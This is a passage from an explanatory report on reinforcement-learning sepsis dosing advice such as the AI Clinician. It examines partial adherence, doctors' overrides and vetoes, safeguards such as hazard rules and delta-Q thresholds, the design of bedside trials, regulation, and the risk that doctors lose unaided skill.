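| 95% | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0.550 |

Recommending the best policy can lead to worse results than usual care if doctors follow only part of it. In one example, this happens unless doctors follow the policy more than 95% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that, for any adherence level between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which partly following the best policy is worse than usual care by an arbitrarily large amount. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that sepsis treatment works this way.

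Their remedy is to choose recommendations on the assumption that doctors will follow only some of them, now and later:

v(s) = θ × (value of the best action) + (1 − θ) × (average value of doctors' usual actions)

The AI Clinician calculates Q-values as if doctors will follow the policy at every later step. Here, the value of each action includes future values of v, which account for doctors reverting to habit at later steps. In the small example, the system would recommend usual care whenever adherence was below 95%.

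If the model of patients is correct and θ is known, advice chosen this way can never do worse than usual care on average. If developers know only a range for θ, they can plan for its lowest value. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) presents a method that does not require the adherence level in advance. None of these approaches protects patients from a policy whose estimates are wrong.

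The size of the problem depends on what doctors do when they ignore the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated patients with five levels of illness and three possible drug doses. The best policy was a low dose for the two healthiest levels and a high dose for the others. They measured how much value was lost by recommending this policy without allowing for partial adherence:

| What doctors do without advice | Largest loss | Adherence above which the original policy is still the best advice |
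|---|---|---|
| Always give a low dose | 6.52% | 82% |
| Always give a medium dose | 0.97% | 51% |
| Always give a high dose | Close to 0% | 20% |

When decisions are unrelated, as with one treatment choice for each new patient, partial adherence reduces the benefit but does not change the best advice. In sepsis treatment, it can change the best advice too, because a patient may need a dozen or more decisions, each affecting the next.

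### Good overrides and bad ones

The equation also treats overrides as if doctors made them at random. Under that assumption, more adherence is always at least as good as less, provided that the system adjusts its advice, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that trying to increase adherence is always beneficial. That conclusion does not hold if doctors override the system because they have information it lacks.

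Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, proves this with a simple case. Two kinds of patient are equally common, and each of two treatments works for only one kind. Only the clinician can tell which kind a patient is. Any treatment rule based on the model's data succeeds half the time, but a recommendation that prompts the clinician to use their own judgement succeeds every time. An intensive-care doctor could get this sort of information from a passive leg raise. Real tests are less reliable than the clinician's knowledge in the proof, so the advantage would be smaller.

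Della Penna therefore separates the value of following a treatment rule from the value of recommending it to doctors who may override it. A hospital buying decision support needs to know the value of recommending the rule, but estimates from old records usually give the value of following it.

Overrides can help or hurt, and the overall override rate doesn't show which. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time, reducing profitability by 5.8%. But their overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had little past data on them.

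A second invented example shows the same thing for treatment. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations that depart from usual care. Seventy are helpful, worth +1 each, and 30 are harmful, worth −2 each. If a doctor stops a recommendation, the patient gets usual care, worth 0. The second row uses the stopping rates from Festor and colleagues' mock ward.

| What doctors do | Helpful ones followed | Harmful ones followed | Net benefit |
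|---|---|---|---|
| Follow everything | 70 | 30 | +10 |
| Stop 29% of the helpful and 83% of the harmful | 49.7 | 5.1 | about +40 |
| Stop 45% of both | 38.5 | 16.5 | +5.5 |
| Stop 83% of both | 11.9 | 5.1 | about +2 |

Doctors follow about 55 of the 100 recommendations in both the second and third rows, but the benefit is seven times as large when they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Doctors who do this well can get four times the benefit of following every recommendation. If they can't tell the difference, every override reduces the average benefit, because the recommendations are beneficial on average.

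The mock ward's stopping rates are probably too favourable for this purpose. Its unsafe doses were extreme and most specialists would accept its safe doses, whereas a helpful departure may look strange. If doctors stopped 60% of the helpful recommendations and 70% of the harmful ones, the benefit would be +10, the same as if they followed every recommendation.

### Does a doctor's veto make the policy safe?

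Developers often describe these systems as decision support and leave the final choice to a doctor. The argument that this makes a learned policy safe has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system only gives advice, so a recommended dose reaches a patient only if a doctor orders it.
2. Doctors recognise recommendations that would harm their patients.
3. When doctors recognise a harmful recommendation, they reject it and treat the patient as they would have done anyway.
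4. Therefore, patients do no worse than they would under usual care.

Doctors control the orders as long as the software cannot adjust a drip by itself. But they do not always recognise harmful advice, since the doctors Festor and colleagues tested would have let some unsafe doses through.

Advice can also change a doctor's treatment even when the doctor rejects it. In the same experiment, doctors changed their noradrenaline doses after seeing unsafe advice, even though they would have stopped most of it.

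A veto has another weakness when treatment involves a series of decisions. In the earlier example, restricting fluid at noon and refusing a vasopressor at four o'clock were each reasonable, but together they harmed the patient. A doctor who checks each recommendation separately could miss this. The conclusion therefore does not follow even if doctors recognise every recommendation that is harmful by itself.

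Safety alone does not justify using the system, since a doctor could achieve it by ignoring all the advice. For patients to benefit, doctors must also accept helpful recommendations they would not have thought of themselves. But a useful new recommendation and a dangerous one can both look wrong. If doctors reject whatever looks wrong, they block the dangerous advice but lose most of the benefit. Accepting surprising advice because the system may be right lets some dangerous advice through.

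The dilemma does not apply equally to every error. A veto works well when a doctor can find a specific reason to reject a surprising dose, such as a leaking heart valve that the model did not take into account. It works much less well when the policy recommends an ordinary-looking dose that is slightly too high because sicker patients in the records got lower doses for unrelated reasons. Nothing at the bedside would reveal that error, or confirm a helpful recommendation based on a pattern that doctors had never noticed.

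Experience may not resolve the dilemma, since doctors never see the results of advice they reject. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which even a fully rational person in this position may keep overruling a machine indefinitely.

### Offering several near-equivalent treatments

Recommending several treatments that are almost equally good can reduce the harm when doctors follow only part of a policy. Tang and colleagues' method uses a margin, chosen in advance, that limits how far a treatment's value can fall below the best achievable value. If the best achievable value in a state is 80 and the margin is 5%, every recommended treatment should have a value of at least 76.

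It isn't enough to list every treatment whose ordinary Q-value is above 76, because those Q-values assume that doctors will make the best choice at every later step. A small loss at each of 14 steps could add up to a large one. Tang and colleagues instead assume that the doctor always picks the worst treatment on every list:

V(s) = the lowest Q(s, a) among the listed treatments

A treatment qualifies only if it would still be within the margin after a series of such choices. They proved that this works when patients never return to an earlier state and rewards are never negative. Neither condition holds for their sepsis model, so there the method aims to stay within the margin but is not guaranteed to do so.

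With a 5% margin, half of the sepsis states had more than one recommended treatment. The estimated value of these lists of treatments was 84.3 under one method, compared with 91.6 for the single best treatments, and 89.7 under another, compared with 92.2. The lists' estimated value was therefore 3% to 8% lower, but still well above the doctors' 73.1.

These estimates also assume that doctors choose from the list 99% of the time, but doctors who saw a list in the 2026 experiment usually chose something that wasn't on it. Lists also tended to be longer for healthier patients, for whom the choice probably matters less.

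A doctor who compromises between two listed treatments may choose one that is not on the list. For some states, Tang and colleagues' method rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to giving neither. They suggest that these patients may have been so ill that the outcome would be similar either way. A doctor could not infer from the list that moderate doses of both would be a sensible compromise.

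Software can prevent this by allowing people to choose only from the list. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people playing a wildfire-fighting game. Players with restricted choices scored about 30% higher than players without help, and over 2% higher than the AI alone. This is better evidence for combining human and machine decisions than an estimate from old records, because the researchers observed the results. But the AI was already much better than the unaided players, and nobody has established that an AI has a similar advantage over doctors in treating sepsis. Restricting doctors to the list would also prevent them from rejecting every treatment on it when all of them were dangerous.

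### Advising only when the estimated gain is large

A system could instead stay silent unless it estimates that its advice would make a substantial difference. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, propose a measure called delta-Q:

delta-Q = Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, doctor's action)

In the invented case of the woman with pneumonia, the recommended treatment had a Q-value of 52. If her doctor planned a treatment with a Q-value of 50, delta-Q would be 2, or about one percentage point of survival. If the planned treatment had a Q-value of 38, delta-Q would be 14, or about seven points. A system with a delta-Q threshold of 10 would alert the doctor only in the second case.

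Roggeveen and colleagues developed the measure for ventilator settings, using 1,118 intensive-care admissions of patients with COVID-19. They suggest using sudden changes in delta-Q to alert doctors that a patient needs another look, but did not test these alerts with doctors. They also limited the policy to changing each ventilator setting by at most one step at a time. This blocks abrupt changes, including some that might have been better for the patient.

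Delta-Q is only as reliable as the Q-values used to calculate it. Of 17,182 policies that scored well at first, 44% did poorly when the researchers changed how much weight the evaluation gave to short-term measurements relative to final outcomes such as survival. Looking for large delta-Q values also tends to pick out treatments that look good by chance. For example, the treatment that the rebuilt AI Clinician recommended based on six survivors would have had a large delta-Q.

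Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) add a safeguard against this in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*. Their method can recommend a treatment only if past doctors used it in that state a minimum number of times and its estimated value is at least as high as that of usual care. If no treatment qualifies, the doctor decides. With a minimum of 50 uses, the treatment given to six patients would not qualify.

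When choosing which treatments qualify, Sharma and colleagues also assume that doctors will return to their usual practice afterwards. That assumption would rule out the risky first step in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example, which is beneficial only if doctors also follow the next recommendation.

A threshold should also account for how likely doctors are to follow the advice. For a single decision, advice with a delta-Q of 14 that doctors follow 10% of the time is worth 1.4 points on average, while advice with a delta-Q of 6 that they follow half the time is worth 3. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds this into the policy by subtracting a fixed penalty for each piece of advice. The paper proves that the resulting system gives advice only when advising now, and advising well afterwards, is better than giving no advice from that point on by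 at least the penalty. With a penalty of 2 points, it would give the second piece of advice and withhold the first.

These methods would spare doctors many unnecessary interruptions, but they also make the system less likely to recommend anything new. A treatment that few doctors have tried would not meet the minimum count, and one that most doctors would refuse may not be worth suggesting. The remaining recommendations would mostly be for treatments that a fair number of doctors already use, so they would be easier to trust but could improve less on current practice.

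## What should be shown about doctors' responses before such advice is used at the bedside?

In the sepsis experiments, no real patient received a drug because of the advice. A hospital would want to know whether doctors behave the same way on a working ward, but there is still almost no evidence on that.

### No results yet from the bedside

Researchers at Imperial College London designed two studies of the AI Clinician in British hospitals. The first, XP1, is registered as *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. The system would run in "shadow mode", calculating doses for current patients, but the doctors on duty would not see those doses. Other intensive-care doctors would look at the same patients' data, state the doses they would give, then see the AI's doses and answer again. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* dates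 the ethics committee's opinion to January 2022 and describes a second stage, in which clinicians would see the recommendations.

The second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would run the system on bedside computers for a planned 64 real patients in four intensive-care units. Senior doctors would say whether the recommended dose seemed appropriate, too high or too low, whether it would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if the system were about to give it automatically. The main aim was to test whether the technology worked on a ward, in preparation for a large randomised trial.

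The registry entries contain no results for either study. The entry for XP2 describes XP1 in the past tense, so at least part of XP1 probably took place. XP2 was due to finish in June 2023, but one copy of its entry lists it as not yet recruiting. Another copy, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists its status as unknown and was last updated in February 2023. There are therefore no published figures on how often doctors at the bedside follow, adapt or override the AI Clinician's advice.

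Few other RL systems have been tested prospectively. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviews 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Only three tested their models in a prospective human trial, two used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied entirely on old records. One of the three trials concerned insulin for diabetes, which is easier to evaluate than sepsis treatment because a blood sugar reading a few hours later gives some idea of whether the dose was right. Even good blood sugar results, though, would not show how often doctors had changed the recommended doses.

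The shortage extends beyond RL. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) cites a count of only 86 randomised evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings worldwide up to 2024.

Hospitals have long used simpler software that warns doctors about drug doses and interactions. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of such alerts, depending on the study. These alerts interrupt doctors with general warnings and do not recommend a dose for a particular patient, so the range is a poor predictor of how often doctors would override RL advice. Still, it is a reason to doubt that doctors who considered every recommendation carefully in a 45-minute experiment would keep doing so for months.

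### Four hazards

Developers can check some aspects of safety before any doctor sees the advice. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards in sepsis treatment. They then counted how often doctors in the MIMIC-III records made each unsafe decision and how often the AI Clinician would have recommended it.

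| Hazard | Times the situation arose | Share in which doctors made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Pressure above 95, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low pressure and low central venous pressure, but no fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

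The last situation also required a high central venous pressure. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors broke one of the rules 21,489 times (2.2%) and the AI Clinician 20,079 times (2.0%). The AI Clinician did significantly better than doctors on every hazard except the third. But the significance test treated each decision as independent, and many came from the same patients, so the p-values are probably too small.

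The doctors' breaches weren't necessarily mistakes. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, with lower lactate and no sedation, and may have decided to tolerate it. A patient with a brain injury may also need a high blood pressure. Some of the policy's breaches could be justified in the same way, but only if they occurred in patients who needed or could tolerate the exception.

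The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, an amount they found by trial and error. Breaches fell to 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors' total but only about 6% fewer than the original policy's. A penalty discourages unsafe actions without forbidding them, so the retrained policy would still break a rule about once in every 52 recommendations. In a unit that received 120 recommendations a day, doctors would see two or three unsafe ones daily. A fixed limit in the software could block them all, but someone would have to decide what the system should recommend instead.

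Retraining lowered the policy's estimated value from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. Part of that drop comes from the penalties, which count against the score. The original 99.5 is hard to believe, because if survival was still worth +100 and death −100, it would mean that practically every patient survived.

### Reading simulated patients

Rules catch only the hazards someone anticipated. Ji and colleagues used a more open-ended check on their rebuilt AI Clinician. They used the model to predict how a real patient would have fared under its policy, and compared the prediction with the patient's medical notes. They looked for cases in which the policy was unusually aggressive or the model was unusually optimistic.

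One patient had died but survived in all of the model's simulations. The notes recorded pneumonia behind a large lung tumour, and the model overestimated the patient's chances because it had no information about the tumour. In simulations of the woman recovering from heart surgery, blood pressure barely changed after a vasopressor, although the real drug had visibly raised it earlier in her stay.

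A doctor who reads a few of these cases can find reasons why colleagues would reject the advice, and developers can fix some of the problems before anyone loses trust in the system. However, the reviewer has full notes and plenty of time, so the review can show which recommendations a careful doctor would object to, but not whether a busy one would notice them.

### Can clinicians tell the advice from a colleague's plan?

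Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues (2025) propose a "Clinician Turing Test" in *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*. ARDS, acute respiratory distress syndrome, is a severe form of lung failure that often accompanies sepsis. Their system, the AI ventilator assistant, recommends treatment for ventilated patients with both conditions. It is unclear from the protocol's summary whether the system uses RL.

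The researchers plan to recruit 350 critical-care clinicians from six American hospitals and show each of them nine written cases. Each case will include a treatment plan, randomly chosen from either the AI or the clinicians who treated the patient. Participants will guess the source of each plan and rate how safe and appropriate it is. The AI will pass if an equivalence test shows that their guesses are close enough to 50% accurate, the level expected by chance. A study too small to find a difference would therefore not count as a pass. The researchers expected results in 2026.

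Passing would be good evidence that the plans look like ordinary care. It would be weaker evidence of safety, because an average can hide rare, serious errors. If 5% of the AI's plans were so bad that everyone identified them, and participants guessed at random about the rest, overall accuracy would be 51.25%, which could easily be mistaken for chance. The safety ratings might reveal the problem if the researchers look at the worst plans as well as the average.

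A program that merely copied doctors would pass the test, but a better RL policy could fail because participants could recognise it by its departures from usual care. The test is therefore more useful for the parts of a policy's advice that are meant to match usual care.

### Running unseen beside normal care

Vignettes and simulations use cases that researchers have tidied up, whereas in shadow mode the system must handle missing blood tests, late entries and patients unlike those in its training data. XP1 would have measured how often the necessary data were available and how long the system took to respond. Both matter for doctors' behaviour too, since advice based on a two-hour-old blood pressure deserves less weight.

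XP1 would also have recorded doctors' doses before and after they saw the advice, letting researchers calculate the weight of advice for real, current patients. The researchers chose which advice was unsafe in the mock ward, whereas shadow mode would show the policy's own mistakes at their natural rate. Doctors could also say which doses they considered too high or too low.

But shadow mode shows little about what would happen if doctors followed the policy for a whole day. Suppose the policy recommends a vasopressor at noon and the duty doctor gives fluid instead. By four o'clock the patient's condition reflects the fluid, and the next recommendation is based on that condition. Each recommendation is the first step of a course of treatment that nobody carries out. The doctors judging the advice also have no responsibility for the patient, and may be bolder or more careless than they would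 be on duty.

HDR UK's *Retrospective Validation of the AI Clinician Algorithm for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* records a separate plan, approved in December 2021, to compare the AI Clinician's advice with past patients' outcomes at Imperial's hospitals and retrain it on the hospitals' data. The entry lists no outputs. Such a check could show whether a policy learned from Boston patients suits patients in London, but it would not show how doctors respond to the advice.

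### Doctors want a trial, and a trial needs doctors

Several clinicians in the 2023 think-aloud study said they would want trial evidence before trusting the system. A trial can produce that evidence only if doctors follow the advice often enough to change what patients receive. Angeli Gazola and colleagues describe an earlier version of this problem, in which researchers may need some sign that a system works before they can justify using it on patients, but that sign is hard to get without using it.

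When doctors follow less of the advice, a trial needs many more patients to detect a benefit. The AI Clinician's developers estimated that it could reduce deaths from sepsis by 10% in relative terms. Suppose 30% of patients die under usual care and 27% would die if doctors always followed the advice. A trial would need about 3,550 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If doctors followed only a third of the advice and patients got a third of the benefit, 29% would die, and the trial would need about 32,700 patients in each group, nine times as many.

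A smaller trial would probably find no difference, and nobody could tell whether the advice was useless or doctors had ignored it. Sceptical doctors might take the result as confirmation of their doubts and follow the advice even less.

Pressing doctors to comply would allow a smaller trial, but it would show what happens when doctors obey the policy, whereas most hospitals would use it as advice. Forcing them to comply would also remove their chance to stop a dangerous dose, which would be hard to justify for a policy with known defects.

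The earlier steps can help a little. A doctor who knows that specialists have reviewed the policy's strangest recommendations, and that the software blocks the worst, has more reason to try an unfamiliar dose within those limits. But these safeguards are not evidence that the dose saves lives. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends treating most such outputs as hypotheses and calls for prospective studies focused on safety before the outputs guide treatment.

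The amount of evidence needed depends partly on what the advice would do. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require. By that standard, the fluid and noradrenaline parts of a sepsis recommendation may need different evidence. A nurse can turn noradrenaline down and see the effect within minutes, but removing a litre of unneeded fluid can take many hours.

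### What a trial should record

To interpret its result, a trial would need more than deaths and a count of accepted recommendations.

| What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The doctor's plan before seeing the advice | Whether the advice changed anything or merely matched the plan |
| The response to fluid and vasopressor separately | Partial acceptance |
| When each treatment started | Whether a doctor rejected the advice or followed it two hours later |
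| The dose the patient received | Whether nurses' adjustments cancelled the change |
| The reason for each override | Whether the doctor knew something the model did not |
| Recommendations nobody opened | Whether the doctor disagreed or never looked |

The British studies would each have supplied part of this evidence. In XP1, doctors were asked for a plan before and after seeing the advice, but they were not treating the patient. XP2 would involve the treating doctors and record the doses patients received, but its listed questions do not include what the doctor would prescribe without the advice. A doctor who answered that the advice would change the prescription could mean a change of 10 mL an hour or 500 mL an hour.

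Asking doctors to state their plan before they see the advice may change how they respond to it, so a trial could ask for the plan in only a random sample of decisions. Comparing these with the other decisions would show how much the question itself affected doctors' behavior. Asking doctors to select their reasons on screen is also unreliable, because a doctor with a deteriorating patient will choose whichever option closes the window. A few short interviews soon after the decision might be more informative than thousands of these responses.

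Nurses' responses matter as well. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed a small group of doctors and nurses at three London hospitals about the AI Clinician. Experienced nurses there adjust vasopressors within limits that consultants set. When shown the system's advice for one patient, a senior nurse could not see why it would keep a small vasopressor dose running after blood pressure had reached its target. Another nurse would have kept the vasopressor going and reduced the fluid. On a real ward, either nurse could have changed the treatment after the doctor had accepted the advice. XP2 was planned for doctors only, with studies of nurses to follow.

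The interviews also suggest that the time of day could affect a trial's results. A junior doctor would follow the system at night only if its advice was sensible and agreed with their own view, and would still prefer a colleague's opinion. If doctors use the advice very differently when few colleagues are around, a trial that averaged day and night shifts could miss this.

### What the law expects of the doctor

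Regulators also rely on human review. In the United States, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device. According to guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations.

The feature lists in the sepsis experiments would be a poor basis for such a review because they did not explain the recommended dose. To check the AI Clinician's advice, a doctor would need to know at least how many past patients had received that treatment, how they fared and what the model had left out. Even then, the doctor could not confirm within a few minutes that the dose was right. The software might also fail the other conditions, and the FDA could then regulate it as a device regardless of what it showed the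 doctor.

The European Union's AI Act addresses the doctor's behaviour more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or override the output, and the system must help them stay aware of automation bias. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

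The earlier argument about a doctor's veto depends on doctors overriding the system when they should. An override button and a manual that mentions automation bias are not evidence that they will. The mock ward study measured how often doctors stopped extreme doses. Regulators could reasonably ask for the same measurement with less obvious errors, along with the rate at which doctors stop safe advice.

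The AI products already approved offer little experience to draw on. University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* notes that they mainly replicate predictions that people make, such as classifying skin lesions. In Britain, the professional body for intensive care, FICM, recommends that departments appraise the evidence for a model before using it, check that it has regulatory clearance, and use it only for its stated purpose. Under that last recommendation, a tool cleared to advise senior doctors, for example, would need to be reassessed before a hospital let nurses adjust drips with it overnight.

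### Learning from overrides

Singh and colleagues, at a company called Altitude, propose using doctors' overrides to train a system once it is in use. They treat each override as a sign that the doctor preferred another treatment, much as developers train language models on people's preferences between two answers. They have not yet reported test results.

They sort overrides by cause, because each calls for a different response:

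| Cause | What the developers should do |
|---|---|
| The doctor knows something about the patient that the system does not | Add the missing information |
| The doctor has the same information but disagrees | Revise the estimated value of the treatment |
| The doctor agrees but lacks time or staff | Leave the override out of the training data |
| A hospital rule forbids the treatment | Tell the system about the rule |
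| The doctor lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | Support the doctor and keep the recommendation |

In sepsis, a doctor may withhold recommended fluid because of a passive leg raise result that the system lacks. This override shows that the system needs the test result. If the system instead learned that fluid is a poor choice for patients with those readings, it would give worse advice about the next such patient who needed fluid.

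The last row addresses what the company calls suppression bias. Suppose that 35 of 50 doctors reject a good treatment because they have never started it themselves. A simple program would conclude that the treatment is bad and stop recommending it. The proposal therefore gives more weight to doctors who are skilled in the area concerned:

P(doctor prefers a′ to r) = σ(β × [R(a′) − R(r)])

Here r is the recommendation, a′ is the doctor's alternative and R is the value of each. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β rises with the doctor's skill. Suppose the alternative is at first equally likely to be one point better or one point worse than the recommendation. If a doctor with a β of 3 overrides the recommendation, the alternative is then 20 times as likely to be better as worse. With a β of 0.5, it is only 1.6 times as likely. Likewise, the program learns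 almost nothing from a doctor who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought.

The weak point is the measure of doctors' skill, which the program has to infer along with everything else. If that measure depended partly on how doctors responded to the program's advice, the program could give less weight to those who had noticed its mistakes. The causes of overrides are also hidden, because doctors don't label them.

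Even with a good measure of skill, the system could still simply learn to agree with doctors. The company wants overrides to fall because the recommendations have incorporated doctors' judgement. But when a policy is meant to improve on doctors, a falling override rate could mean either that its advice is better or that it is just closer to what they already do. For example, a program trained on clinicians' refusals to start a vasopressor before fluid in the 2023 study would have dropped a reasonable option, and its acceptance rate would have gone up.

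Patients' outcomes could in principle correct this. Singh and colleagues designed their method for long-term illnesses such as heart failure, where the same doctor sees the same patients for years and the results of a decision often become clear. They consider intensive care a much poorer source of this evidence, because decisions are one-off and there is little follow-up. In sepsis, survival is weak evidence about whether any one override was right, so it would be safer for people to review override records and fix specific defects, such as a missing variable, than to retrain the policy automatically on those records.

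### Loss of unaided skill

Doctors need good judgement to know when to override AI advice, and regular use of AI might weaken that judgement. Micocci and colleagues warn that overusing tools like the AI Clinician could damage doctors' ability to make decisions, but they did not measure this.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a video of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using such a system. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

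The doctors were experienced, which makes the fall more worrying, and chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, included 19 doctors, and did not randomise which examinations used AI. The patients examined without AI may have differed before and after it was introduced. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from choosing a dose. A doctor treating sepsis still has to examine the patient and watch the response to treatment, which may help preserve some of the doctor's judgement.

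Researchers testing dosing advice should still check whether relying on it weakens doctors' unaided skills. Doctors in the mock ward had trained and worked without the system, so the 83% stopping rate comes from people whose skills were intact. A doctor who has taken advice on every dose for two years might stop fewer unsafe doses, and would also have to manage alone whenever the system went down. XP2 planned to log such outages. A longer study could give doctors a few cases without advice and a few with unsafe advice, both before the system arrives and every six months afterwards, and compare their results with those of doctors in units that never used it.
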